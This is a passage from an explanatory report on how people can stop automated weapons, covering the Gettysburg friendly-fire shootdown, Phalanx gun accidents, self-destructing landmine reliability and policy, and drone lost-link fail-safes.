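Observers on Gettysburg also thought that all friendly aircraft had already landed, Marine Corps Times reports, and this false belief made the missing replies look meaningful. But the Houthis had responded to the strikes sooner than expected, and commanders had assigned more of the jets to defend the ships. The change surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern. A crew that thinks every friendly aircraft has landed will almost certainly take an unidentified object flying toward the carrier for an attacker. A jet coming in to land also flies toward the carrier and loses height, so it can resemble a cruise missile, much as the Tornado descending to its base resembled an anti-radiation missile.

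The strike group also faced real threats, and shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones at around that time, according to a US official cited in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Preceding weeks | IFF and Link 16 fail repeatedly. Reports of the faults do not properly reach senior officers. |
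| Evening of 21 December | Link 16 drops out for about three hours. The Houthis attack earlier than expected. |
| As the jets return | The watch changes, the ship's radar coverage is reduced, and the Hawkeye's radar malfunctions. The jets appear as "unknown". |
| 11:25 p.m. Zulu (2:25 a.m. local time) | Gettysburg fires its first SM-2. The strike group's lawyer sees friendly markings on the supposed missile, and a voice on the radio says "Stop shooting at us". |
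| 92 seconds after the first shot | Gettysburg fires at a second jet. |
| Soon afterwards | The crew targets a third jet. Someone on board shouts "abort", and the ship does not fire. |
| Until almost 11:30 p.m. Zulu | The battle watch captain gives no order to stop. |

### Ninety-two seconds between the shots

WHRO reported the 92-second interval. It is about twice as long as the 45-second stopping sequence in the earlier illustration, so a group that noticed the mistake at once could have prevented the second launch. It is less clear how much of the interval was actually available, because the published accounts put the lawyer's observation and the radio call in the same minute as the first launch but do not give the seconds.

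Several people had the authority to intervene. The investigators found that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, told the site that senior officers are obliged to override an order that could be wrong or dangerous. Meeting that obligation in 92 seconds would have been hard, because the admiral would have had to hear of the mistake, believe it, and get an order through to a ship whose crew was ignoring or not hearing calls to cease fire.

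The criticism of the battle watch captain is easier to accept. This officer appears to have belonged to the admiral's staff, not the cruiser's crew, and had almost five minutes to act. Other friendly jets were still in the air after the second shot, and the officer could have ordered the cruiser to hold fire without first working out which tracks were wrong. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for a possible friendly-fire incident, but it saves time only once somebody is sure enough to use it. Marine Corps Times reports that by the time commanders saw what was happening, it was too late for the call to avert the disaster.

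The third jet is the best evidence in the case of what a human veto can do, because a shout was enough to stop a mistaken engagement. The person who called "abort" apparently did not need a radio link or a formal order from the admiral's staff, because the people about to fire were close enough to hear. The Navy calls this kind of challenge "forceful backup", meaning that sailors speak up, and keep speaking up, when they think a decision is wrong. The investigators blamed the first two shots on its absence.

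One stop in three attempts is a poor record, and the stop came last, when there was far more evidence of a mistake. By then the first jet was down, and the crew of the second had made several mayday calls, according to Business Insider. WHRO does not identify the person who shouted or explain how that person knew. The stop may therefore reflect the strength of the evidence more than the crew's ability to catch a new error.

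The group destroyed four Houthi weapons that night and fired twice at friendly jets, so about one engagement in three was wrong. The true share was lower if the ships also fired at Houthi weapons and missed. At one in three, the illustrative operator from the earlier veto calculation would reduce harm even if a mistaken engagement did only a twelfth as much harm as stopping a correct one. The crew could not have known this rate beforehand, but after the first report of a hit on a friendly jet, it had good reason to treat every unknown contact differently.

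### Whether the ship stopped the second missile

Accounts differ on what happened to the second SM-2. *Stress of Houthi Combat Was a Key Factor in Series of Costly Navy Mishaps* (Military.com, 2025) reports that the ship "stopped the second missile shortly before impact", while The Washington Times reports that the missile deactivated. If the crew did stop it, this would be a rare example of an abort that saved an aircraft.

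The evidence favours a miss. According to the passages of the investigation quoted by Marine Corps Times, both airmen felt the jet shake as the missile went by and then saw it explode in the water. A Super Hornet is about 18 metres long, so the pilot's estimate of one to two plane lengths is consistent with the 100 feet (30 metres) that Fox News reported two days after the incident. WHRO reports that the missile passed under the jet instead of behind it, but also that it detonated in the water. The Navy's summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), calls the event a "near miss" and does not mention an abort.

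Some kinds of abort are hard to reconcile with what the airmen saw. If the crew had commanded the missile to self-destruct, it should have blown up in the air. If they had disarmed it, an explosion in the water would be surprising. The burned-out motor proves little, since this type of missile normally coasts for the last part of a long flight.

If the crew instead cut off the missile's guidance, it would have coasted past the jet and into the sea, as the airmen described. That would also help explain why a missile designed to explode close to its target did not do so at 30 metres. If the shout of "abort" came while the second missile was still in flight, the crew might have dropped that engagement along with the one against the third jet, and both versions would be partly true.

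That reconstruction is possible, but nothing published supports it directly. The two news stories that describe a stop don't identify who ordered it, when, or how. Business Insider, which reviewed the investigation before its release, reported that the missile corrected its course to pursue the jet and narrowly missed it. The second shot therefore should not count as a successful abort unless the Navy releases evidence of one.

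Ten months earlier, in February 2024, a German warship in the Red Sea mistakenly fired missiles at a US MQ-9 Reaper drone. According to Business Insider, the missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

### What the Aegis system contributed

People ordered both shots, but Aegis contributed to the mistake by making friendly jets look like unknown objects to the crew. The ship had the latest version of the system, according to the American Homefront Project (2025), a public radio collaboration that covers the military.

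Part of the fault lay in software that other ships also used. The War Zone reports that a Navy officer told reporters the problem in how IFF worked with the ship's other systems "was not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". The officer described several faults in the Aegis code that posed some risk to the crews of the more than 30 US surface warships that had taken part in the fighting in the region.

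The investigators nevertheless blamed the captain most. They reasoned that he could have understood the state of his equipment and the weakness of his watch team, and allowed for both. They also faulted the crew for relying too heavily on technology that had already given trouble. According to The Washington Times, "multiple data points" should have shown that the aircraft were friendly. These criticisms are fair for the hours before the attack, when Hodges could have asked for a list of broken equipment and required more evidence before any shot at an unknown contact. They are weaker for the last seconds, because nobody had told the sailors advising him that their IFF was unreliable.

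The software fault was widespread, which can support either side. If many ships had it and only Gettysburg shot down a jet, something particular to Gettysburg probably mattered a great deal, such as its lack of practice with the carrier's aircraft. But a fault that rarely causes accidents will usually cause its first one on a single ship, and that ship's crew will then look exceptionally careless. The Navy has not published how often crews on other ships with the fault mistook a friendly jet for a threat and caught the error.

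This investigation at least looks beyond the control room, which Ding found official inquiries seldom do. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the strike group. He thought an accurate assessment would have encouraged "a questioning attitude" and better backup. His comment places one remedy well before the engagement, when a commander decides whether a ship with failing identification equipment should run air defence at all.

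### What the Navy changed

The Navy says it has spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting faults in Aegis, and that the work continues. It has also begun 15 training initiatives, led by the organisation that develops tactics for its surface ships. The officer who oversaw the investigation recommended sending the report to dozens of units so that they could change their practices. According to Breaking Defense, the Navy has set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to incorporate lessons from accidents into training.

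The software repairs and better training should help sailors notice an error, and the training should also help them speak up. The published remedies include much less on getting an order to stop through to the ship. The Navy has not described a new alarm or a reserved radio channel for calls to cease fire, though it may have introduced one without announcing it, since much of the report is still secret.

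Fatigue also remains a problem. After two fatal collisions in 2017 the Navy set stricter rules on rest for its surface ships, but carrier strike groups operate under their own rules, according to John Cordle, a retired captain who worked on the standards. A senior official said that 18,000 positions at sea were unfilled, which makes it hard to shorten nine-hour watches.

Hodges left his post in January 2025. Marine Corps Times reports that the Navy relieved him. The Washington Times reports that he had completed a standard two-year tour and that the redacted report does not state whether the Navy removed him for cause. The Navy says it took action regarding everyone involved but will not say what action.

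### Close-in guns that hit friendly ships and aircraft

A supervisor has much less time to stop the Phalanx gun than to stop the missiles on Gettysburg. The gun picks targets mainly by their movement, engaging objects that approach the ship fast enough and on a threatening course, and it has no IFF of its own. It fires at least 3,000 rounds a minute, so if an operator takes two seconds to react, it has already fired about 100 shells.

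In October 1989 the amphibious cargo ship El Paso was practising with its Phalanx gun against a target drone off the US East Coast. The gun hit the drone, then fired at it again as it fell toward the sea because it still met the gun's criteria for a threat. Shells struck the bridge of the helicopter carrier Iwo Jima, another ship in the exercise, killing an officer and wounding a petty officer.

The next accident happened in combat, during the Gulf War. On 25 February 1991, Iraq fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles toward coalition ships off Kuwait. The battleship Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metallised strips that confuses radar. The frigate Jarrett was a few miles away with its Phalanx in automatic mode, and the gun fired a burst at the chaff. Four rounds hit Missouri but caused no serious injury. A missile from the British destroyer Gloucester shot down one of the Silkworms.

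In the third case, a person gave the order to fire too soon. On 4 June 1996, an American A-6 Intruder was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri during a gunnery exercise in the Pacific. The ship's Phalanx gun shot down the aircraft instead of the target. Both airmen ejected and survived. The investigation concluded that the gunnery officer had ordered the gun to open fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's range.

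Phalanx has a hold-fire control, so each of these crews had a way to stop the gun. What they lacked was time after it had begun to fire:

| Accident | Stop control | Time to use it | Would it have worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Paso, 1989 | Hold fire | A few seconds, while the wreck was falling | Yes, if someone had noticed that Iwo Jima was in the line of fire before the gun fired again |
| Jarrett, 1991 | Hold fire | Almost none during a short burst | Only for shells still in the gun |
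| Yugiri, 1996 | Hold fire, or not giving the order to fire | Plenty before the order, almost none after it | Yes, before the order |

The crews could have achieved more by limiting beforehand where the gun could fire. Designers already set sectors in which Phalanx will not fire, to keep it from hitting its own ship. A similar sector could protect a neighbouring ship, but it would have to move whenever either ship moved, and it would leave a gap in the defence. On an exercise the gap would not matter, since no one is attacking. El Paso's crew could also have taken the gun out of automatic mode as soon as it hit the drone.

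Jarrett's crew faced a harder choice, because two real missiles were in the air and they could not tell in advance that the gun would fire at another ship's chaff. Holding Phalanx back to protect Missouri would have left Jarrett without its last defence during an attack. The damage was slight, so leaving the gun on automatic may have been right even though it fired at the wrong target.

### The gun at Lohatla

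People often cite a 2007 accident in South Africa as a case of a robot weapon killing its own side. On 12 October, during an exercise at the Lohatla training ground, a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun swung away from its target and fired along the line of guns beside it, killing nine soldiers and wounding more than ten others.

Early press reports suggested that a computer fault had made the gun fire until its magazines were empty, while an officer tried and failed to shut it down. After an official inquiry, South Africa's defence minister attributed the accident to a mechanical failure. Later accounts describe a much shorter burst.

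Whether anyone could have stopped the burst depends on how long it lasted. The two barrels each fire about 550 rounds a minute, or about 18 a second combined. Emptying magazines holding 500 rounds in total would take about 27 seconds, which might be long enough for someone nearby to cut the power. A burst of 20 rounds is over in little more than a second. The crew had ordinary controls for stopping fire, but if the later accounts are right, they had no time to use them.

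If the minister's explanation is correct, no targeting software selected the soldiers, so Lohatla is weak evidence about machines that choose targets. It is better evidence about the last step of the stopping sequence. Releasing the trigger would stop the gun from firing, but would not stop it from turning if its traversing mechanism had failed. A solid metal block that keeps the barrels from turning toward people would work even if no one noticed the fault, and it would not depend on the traversing mechanism.

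### Ships hit while their defences were inactive

These accidents give a commander a reason to keep a gun switched off when friendly forces are near, but attacks on two other ships show the danger of doing so. On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the US frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf, and both hit. The first spread burning fuel through the ship without exploding, and the second exploded. The attack killed 37 sailors.

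Stark's Phalanx was on standby because the crew did not expect an attack from Iraq, which was at war with Iran and whose jets often flew over the Gulf to strike ships trading with Iranian ports. An automatic gun could also have endangered friendly or neutral aircraft that came close. These were understandable reasons on an ordinary evening, but the crew knew about the Iraqi jet well before the jet fired and did not raise the ship's defences as it approached. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, found that the rules of engagement allowed Stark to defend itself and that its officers had failed to use the means they had.

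The missiles took almost two minutes to arrive, which should have been enough time to switch Phalanx to an active mode. But the crew did not detect the launches, and learned of the attack only when a lookout saw a missile seconds before it hit. In automatic mode, the gun would have been searching for missiles the whole time.

Still, the 37 deaths cannot all be attributed to the gun being on standby, because switching it on might not have saved the ship. Stark had a single Phalanx, mounted toward the stern, and the ship's superstructure stood between it and the incoming missiles. Even with the gun on, the crew would have had to notice the attack and turn the ship.

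On 14 July 2006, two days into Israel's war with Hezbollah, an anti-ship missile hit the Israeli corvette Hanit about 10 nautical miles off Beirut and killed four sailors. The ship carried both Phalanx and Barak, a short-range missile system designed to shoot down such weapons, but its automatic defences were not active. Israel's navy had not believed that Hezbollah had anti-ship missiles of this kind. The crew also reportedly worried about hitting Israeli aircraft flying in the area.

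A missile at 300 metres per second would cover 10 nautical miles in about a minute. That is enough time for an alert crew with its sensors on to respond, but a crew that has ruled out the threat is unlikely to be looking for it. Hanit's crew was sure that nothing hostile could be coming, much as Gettysburg's crew was sure that nothing friendly could be.

### The cost of leaving a defence off

The veto formula deals with one shot at a time. Standby lasts for hours, so a commander has to compare risks over the whole period. Leaving a defence active saves lives on balance if:

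chance of a surprise attack × chance that the defence stops it × deaths from the attack > chance of a mistaken engagement × deaths from the mistake

Suppose an active defence would stop half of all surprise attacks, an attack that got through would kill 37 people, as on Stark, and a mistaken engagement would kill an aircrew of two. The ship should then leave its defence active if a surprise attack is more than about a ninth as likely as a mistaken engagement. If the mistake would instead destroy an airliner carrying 290 people, like the one Vincennes shot down, the attack would have to be almost 16 times as likely as the mistake.

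The second figure matters more for long-range missiles than for Phalanx, which reaches only about a mile and so can't hit an airliner at cruising height. The gun mainly threatens helicopters, low-flying jets and neighbouring ships. There is therefore a strong case for leaving it active on a warship sailing alone in dangerous waters, and for putting it on standby on a ship landing a helicopter in a crowded formation.

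Death counts alone can't show whether ships are safer with their defences active or on standby, because they leave out how long ships spend in each state. The three Phalanx accidents killed one person in total, whereas 41 sailors died on Stark and Hanit, so the counts seem to favour active defences. But Phalanx may have caused so few deaths partly because crews have seldom left it in automatic mode near friendly forces, and thousands of quiet hours on standby produce no accident reports. Comparing the rates would require navies to publish the hours spent in each mode, along with mistaken engagements and attacks.

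A close-in gun can help defend a ship if it is ready to fire. In January 2024 the US destroyer Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile. At 300 metres per second, the missile was five or six seconds from the ship, which left too little time to decide whether to switch the gun on.

Crews can also choose a setting between fully automatic and standby. Phalanx can search for and track targets while leaving the decision to fire to a sailor, so its radar still provides warning. A ship can also set a rule for when to leave standby, such as when an unidentified aircraft comes within a certain distance or points its targeting radar at the ship. Stark would have had much more than two minutes under such a rule, because the jet was visible long before it launched its missiles. Sailors who switch the gun to a higher state of readiness must know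 exactly what it will then do, or they may repeat the mistake of the Patriot battalion that ordered its launchers to ready and shot down Nathan White.

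## Mines built to switch themselves off

Mines are the oldest automated weapons. Someone lays a mine and leaves, and it explodes when any person, vehicle or ship comes close enough. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to mines. The treaty that does, unlike the directive, sets numerical limits on how soon a weapon must switch itself off and how often it may fail to. Failures also leave evidence, because clearance teams can count the mines that did not destroy themselves.

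### The one-hour rule at sea

During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid mines that broke loose and went on sinking merchant and fishing boats after the fighting ended. In 1907, governments agreed to Hague Convention VIII. According to the text published by the US State Department, it requires a drifting contact mine to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it "ceases to control" it, and an anchored mine to become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.

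These are early fail-safe rules, since losing control of the weapon disarms it without anyone having to notice a problem or send an order. But an anchored mine can remain dangerous for as long as its cable holds. Under the convention, navies need only do their utmost to make such mines harmless within a limited time.

*1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article from the US Naval War College, finds that the convention has not strictly applied in any war since 1907. The treaty binds the parties to a war only if all of them have joined it. It also covers only mines that explode on contact, not modern ones that sense a ship's magnetism, sound or pressure. The article concludes that the convention still influenced customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

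### The limits for mines on land

The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states now debate autonomous weapons. For anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, it requires that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup feature, called self-deactivation, that makes it inert when a part such as the battery runs out. With both features, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

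The second limit determines how good the backup has to be:

share still working at day 120 = share that fails to self-destruct × share of those whose backup also fails

If 10% of mines fail to self-destruct, the backup may fail in at most 1% of those, so that no more than 0.1% of all the mines still work (0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001). If only 1% fail to self-destruct, the backup may fail in up to 10% of those. Out of 10,000 activated mines, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days, and up to 10 may still work after 120 days. The other 990 would no longer work as mines, but they would still be on the ground with their explosive inside.

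The limits have several gaps. The protocol requires anti-vehicle mines to have these features only "to the extent feasible" and gives no figures for them. Troops may lay anti-personnel mines with no timer inside a marked and fenced area, as long as they guard it and clear it before they leave. States could postpone compliance for older mines until December 2007. The limits apply to how a mine is "designed and constructed", and nobody has to count afterwards how many mines failed.

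### How the timer and the battery work

US scatterable mines all work in much the same way, according to a 1998 Army manual quoted in *Military Operations* (2002), a report by GAO (then the General Accounting Office), which audits the federal government for Congress. At launch, each mine must receive two signals before it can arm. One is usually physical, such as the spin of an artillery shell. The other is electronic and also starts the self-destruct timer. After a delay that lets it come to rest, the mine tests its own circuits. About 0.5% fail this test and blow up immediately.

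The other mines stay active until something sets them off or their time runs out. Most US systems can be set to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The mines explode after 80% to 100% of the set time, so a four-hour minefield begins to destroy itself after 3 hours and 12 minutes.

A mine can destroy itself only if its timer and detonator work and there is enough current to fire the detonator. The backup is for the battery to go flat, which happens within about 120 days whether or not the timer works. The fuze then has no power, so the mine cannot fire as designed. This is a good backup because most faults that stop the timer will not keep the battery charged. But a battery that dies early also prevents self-destruction and leaves an intact mine on the ground.

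Engineers can multiply the two failure rates only if they know how often the battery outlasts its limit in mines whose timers have already failed. Tests on working mines might not show this because a broken circuit, for example, may draw less current and make the battery last longer.

### What clearance teams found in Kuwait

US forces made their largest combat use of these mines in the 1991 Gulf War, where they reported using 117,634. Nearly all were Gators, a mixture of anti-tank and anti-personnel mines that aircraft drop in cluster bombs. The Pentagon rated self-destruction as 99.99% reliable and self-deactivation as more than 99.999% reliable. It based these figures on proving-ground tests over 14 years, in which none of almost 67,000 mines remained live.

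At that rate, about 12 mines should have failed to self-destruct in the whole war. Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS), an American company that cleared one of seven sectors of Kuwait, reported finding 1,977:

| Mine | Used in the whole war | Found unexploded in one sector |
|---|---|---|
| Gator anti-tank | 89,235 | 205 |
| Gator anti-personnel | 27,535 | 841 |
| RAAM, an anti-tank mine fired by artillery | 432 | 746 |
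| ADAM, an anti-personnel mine fired by artillery | 432 | 185 |
| Total | 117,634 | 1,977 |

CMS employed more than 500 people in Kuwait, about 150 of them retired US military bomb-disposal experts. They recorded the type and number of munitions they found across about 3,100 square kilometres. Kuwait paid the company by the area it cleared rather than by the number of items it found, so CMS had no obvious reason to inflate the count.

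The Department of Defense objected that the company had misidentified ordnance and confused the names of different mines. The department's best evidence was that the company reported finding 746 RAAM mines where only 432 had been fired. It also accused GAO of confusing mines with other unexploded munitions.

The RAAM objection is sound, but it does not show that the official failure rate was right. Even without the artillery mines, the count includes 1,046 Gators, about 90 times the number expected for the whole war. GAO points out that the Pentagon offered no count of its own and had used the company's data in a study of clean-up costs. The Pentagon official in charge of the mine programme had visited the operation in 1992 and thought its recording was thorough and accurate. Some Pentagon experts suggested that US forces might have used many thousands more mines than they reported, which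 could also explain the RAAM figure.

Another possible explanation is that many of the mines never armed. In Gator tests, about 1% of mines broke on landing, and 3% of the remaining anti-tank mines and 5% of the anti-personnel mines did not arm. At those rates, even if every timer had worked, about 4,000 unarmed Gators would have been left across the war zone. If the 99.99% figure covers only mines that armed, the comparison with 12 is partly unfair.

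But failure to arm does not explain the mix of mines that CMS found. Gator bombs carry at least three anti-tank mines for every anti-personnel mine, yet the company found four anti-personnel mines for every anti-tank mine. So the anti-personnel mines were left behind at about 13 times the rate of the anti-tank mines, when, based on the arming tests, the rate should have been less than twice as high. Either the anti-personnel mines also failed in some other way or the company miscounted them.

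The count can't show how many of the 1,977 mines could still have worked, so it doesn't test the battery. Former CMS employees told GAO that the mines could have been hazardous. They also described what they thought were Gators exploding on their own more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the desert heat. If they were right, a flat battery can prevent a mine from detecting a victim but doesn't make its explosive safe.

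It is also unclear whether the mines would have met the later treaty limit of 10%. The 1,977 mines are 1.7% of all those used, but many Gators fell in Iraq, outside the sector. If only a tenth of the mines fell inside the sector, the 1,977 would be almost 17% of the mines there. A reliable rate would require a record of how many mines landed in each area, which the US services often did not keep.

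### Later tests of self-destructing munitions

The Army's manual gave a much higher failure rate than the Pentagon did: 2% to 5% of US scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended. That rate would have meant about 2,400 to 5,900 failures in the Gulf War.

Tests after the war also found problems. A July 2000 Army study put the failure rate of RAAM mines at over 7% with short timers and over 10% with long ones. In a test of Volcano, a system that scatters mines from trucks or helicopters, 66 of 564 mines failed in some way. At least 24 of them had not armed, six exploded early and one exploded late. Only one, about 0.2% of the mines tested, was a dud that could still explode, though a single dud is too few to establish a rate.

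Ground conditions may explain some of the difference between the official rate and these results. Army manuals warn that scatterable mines are less reliable on sand, snow, slopes, vegetation and hard surfaces, and a proving ground cannot reproduce all of these. US bomb-disposal teams plan for failures. Their procedure for Gators was to wait 22 days, about one and a half times the longest timer setting, and then normally to blow up any remaining mines from a distance.

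Cluster bomblets with self-destruct fuzes have shown a similar gap between tests and combat. If the main fuze of an M85 bomblet fails on impact, a second fuze is supposed to destroy the bomblet seconds later. About 1% failed in tests, but *M85*, a 2007 study by King, Dullum and Østern published by Norwegian People's Aid, put the failure rate at about 10% for those Israel fired into southern Lebanon in 2006. The M85 has no battery that would later make a failed bomblet inert. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans such bomblets despite their self-destruct fuzes.

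By 2020 the Pentagon was putting the chance that a US mine would still be active after its set period at 6 in a million, in a question-and-answer document carried by Army Recognition. The Protocol allows 1,000 in a million after 120 days. The 67,000 tests that GAO described cannot establish a rate as low as 6 in a million, because that many tests without a failure would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 45 in a million. The Pentagon's figure also covers only active mines, so it could be correct even if thousands of dead ones remained on the ground.

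### Attacks before the timer runs out

A timer measures how long a mine has been on the ground and can't detect who is approaching it. If a farmer steps on a mine an hour after an aircraft drops it, the mine will explode even if its timer works perfectly. Self-destruction is a form of deactivation, but these mines have no means of disengagement, because they can't be stopped from exploding under one person while staying active against the next.

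Counting mine-days, where one mine-day is one mine active for one day, gives a rough measure of the danger. The table shows the totals for 10,000 activated mines over 30 years, assuming that nobody sets them off or clears them. In the rows with timers, every mine that fails to self-destruct counts as active until its battery runs out on day 120.

| Mines | While the timers run | From then to day 120 | From day 120 to year 30 | Total mine-days |
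|---|---|---|---|---|
| No timer or backup | – | – | – | 110 million |
| The Protocol's limits: 30 days, 10% fail, 0.1% still work at day 120 | 300,000 | 90,000 | 108,000 | 498,000 |
| 15-day timer, 5% fail | 150,000 | 52,500 | 0 | 202,500 |
| 15-day timer, 0.01% fail | 150,000 | 105 | 0 | 150,105 |
| 4-hour timer, 5% fail | 1,667 | 59,917 | 0 | 61,584 |
| 4-hour timer, 0.01% fail | 1,667 | 120 | 0 | 1,787 |

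Even mines that only just meet the Protocol's limits produce less than 1% of the mine-days of mines without timers. Reliability matters most when the timer is short. With a 15-day setting, most of the remaining danger comes from mines working as designed, so cutting the failure rate from 5% to 0.01% removes only about a quarter of total mine-days, whereas shortening the timer to four hours removes more than two-thirds.

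A mine that stays active for months may threaten more civilians per day than one that lasts for hours, because civilians often flee during the fighting and return to their fields afterwards. This is a reason to set strict limits on how many mines may fail to switch off, as well as to require short timers.

In 1991, US troops encountered live American mines. According to an Army report quoted by GAO, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, and units in the ground offensive "found themselves maneuvering in GATOR minefields" they had not known about. The ground war lasted about four days, so mines laid just before it with a 15-day timer would have stayed live throughout. The services attributed no US casualties to American mines, but 46 of the casualties came from mines that nobody identified. A record of where the mines fell and when they would expire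 would have protected these units better than a more reliable timer.

Gators may have killed civilians in Iran in March 2026. Experts consulted by the research group Bellingcat said images from a village near Shiraz appeared to show the anti-tank mines from Gator bombs, CBS News reports. Iranian state media said several people had died and some of the devices had exploded after people handled them. CENTCOM declined to comment, but the United States is the only party to the war known to have Gators. The United States later released a photograph of an F-16 whose bombs may have been the type that carries them, according to the Open Source Munitions Portal (2026).

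If these reports are right, the deaths could have happened even if the timers worked. The anti-tank mine responds to the magnetic disturbance from a large vehicle, but it can also explode when someone moves it. The War Zone notes that it has no known anti-handling device (a fuze meant to kill people who tamper with a mine). The self-destruct explosion is also dangerous, because the mine "could just spontaneously detonate" near people who do not know it is there, Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch told CBS News. The Protocol calls for effective advance warning to civilians unless circumstances do not permit it, and people in a minefield need to know about the timer as well as the mines.

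### The argument over "non-persistent" mines

US policy on anti-personnel mines has changed with almost every recent president. According to the Stimson Center, President Obama ended their use outside the Korean Peninsula in 2014, President Trump allowed self-destructing ones elsewhere in 2020, and President Biden restored Obama's limit in 2022. On 2 December 2025, after Trump cancelled Biden's policy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an interim policy with no geographic limits. Regional commanders may now authorise mines in major contingencies or "other exceptional circumstances". Hegseth also ordered a review to recommend a permanent policy within 90 days.

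The new policy explicitly relies on claims about self-deactivation. The Department of War (2025), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, commits to using only "non-persistent" mines, which have both a self-destruct mechanism and a backup. It goes further than the Protocol by requiring all of them, including anti-tank and hand-laid mines, to self-destruct within 30 days. The department argues that mines that reliably self-destruct in that time "appropriately mitigate humanitarian risks" while slowing an attacker and protecting outnumbered troops. It also orders regular checks on the reliability of stockpiled mines, but it sets no failure rate and does not require anyone to count mines after a battle.

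Critics reject the distinction between persistent and non-persistent mines. Amnesty International USA calls self-destructing mines "equally indiscriminate" because the victim still sets them off. FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, considers the distinction dangerously misleading and points to documented failures. When the Biden administration sent non-persistent mines to Ukraine in 2024, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch said self-deactivation was "not enough" because deminers must assume that any explosive object may go off (The Moscow Times, 2024). Deactivated mines can therefore still keep farmers off their land until someone clears them.

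Amnesty is right about what happens when a person steps on an active mine, but the department is right that a timer makes this far less common. They disagree partly about what to compare the new mines with. Self-destructing mines save many lives compared with old mines that last for decades. But the United States had already given up those older mines, so outside Korea the alternative to the new policy was to use no anti-personnel mines at all. Compared with that, the policy puts civilians in more danger, and the case for it depends on how much the mines help troops. The Gulf War provides little support for the claim that they help, since GAO found no evidence that any of the 117,634 mines had caused enemy losses or restricted enemy movement.

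Mines and unexploded munitions killed 1,945 people and injured 4,325 in 2024, almost 90% of them civilians, according to Landmine Monitor figures in DVB's *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as states exit ban treaty* (2025). These totals do not settle the argument either, because they do not separate self-destructing mines from other mines and munitions.

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty bans all anti-personnel mines that their victims set off, with or without a timer. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal from the treaty in December 2025, and the notice periods for Finland and Poland ended early in 2026. Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that the departing states cited Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, not improvements in mines. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start producing mines.

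All five countries are still parties to Amended Protocol II, so its limits now matter more to them. But a government fortifying its border can avoid those limits by laying mines inside a fenced and guarded area. If an invader overruns the area, the Protocol doesn't require the defender to guard or clear the mines until it regains control. Self-destructing mines would still expire during that time, but mines without timers would stay active with nobody guarding them.

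The US Army is also automating mine-laying. *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026) reports that a driverless truck with a Volcano dispenser laid two minefields in Michigan in May 2026 without human assistance. One dispenser can scatter up to 960 mines over about 32 acres (13 hectares). If such a truck logged each minefield's position and timer setting, it could help prevent a repeat of the record-keeping failures of 1991.

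Hegseth's policy also encourages the services to buy weapons that soldiers can switch on by remote control when a threat appears and off when it passes. Army reports after the Gulf War had recommended mines like this so that commanders could open a safe lane for their own troops. Such a minefield could stay inactive for most of its life, which would cut mine-days far more than a better timer would. But soldiers could not switch it off if the radio link failed, so it would still need a timer.

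## Drones, loitering munitions and robot boats that must be stopped from afar

As with a remote-controlled minefield, people can stop a distant weapon only while the link to it works. The enemy tries to break that link because a drone without its pilot usually misses. The most common method is jamming, which drowns the pilot's signal in radio noise. Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that Anduril, an American maker of drones and military software, says electronic warfare left many drones with effective hit rates of only 10 to 15% early in the war in Ukraine. Jamming also blocks any order to call off a mistaken attack.

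One half of the link between operator and craft carries orders to the craft, and the other returns video and flight data. If the return half fails, the operator can still send an order to stop but no longer sees what is about to happen. If the command half fails, the operator may see a mistake unfolding and be unable to prevent it. The U.S. Air Force (2009) reported that a Predator, an American surveillance drone carrying a Hellfire missile, lost its return link in April 2009. It did not fly back to base, and its wreckage turned up the next day downwind of its last reported position.

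### What a weapon does when its link fails

Designers have to choose in advance what an unmanned craft will do when nobody can reach it:

| Response | Reason to choose it | Hazard in combat |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the mission | Jamming no longer saves the target | Nobody can call off a mistaken attack |
| Hold position or circle | The link often comes back | The craft is easy to shoot down, and may fall anywhere when its fuel runs out |
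| Return to base | Its owners get it back | It may lead the enemy to the launch site, or friendly air defences may take it for an attacker |
| Land or stop | It cannot wander | The enemy can capture it, and other traffic can run into it |
| Self-destruct or end the flight | The enemy does not get a working weapon | The explosion or wreckage can hurt people below |

If a weapon does anything except continue its attack when it loses its link, an enemy with a jammer can end the attack. A fail-safe that made the weapon harmless at that point would protect civilians, but it would also protect enemy soldiers. Armies that face heavy jamming therefore have a strong reason to want weapons that continue.

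A designer can also make a drone's response to a lost link depend on whether the pilot has already chosen a target. The drone might return if it loses the link before that point and continue if it loses the link afterwards. The Pentagon's 2012 policy made a similar distinction, which keeps a drone from choosing targets on its own but does not protect people whom the operator selected by mistake.

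The software also needs a rule for when a link counts as lost. If the limit is half a second without a signal, brief interference will end many missions. If it is ten seconds, a drone flying at 25 metres per second covers 250 metres before its fail-safe starts.

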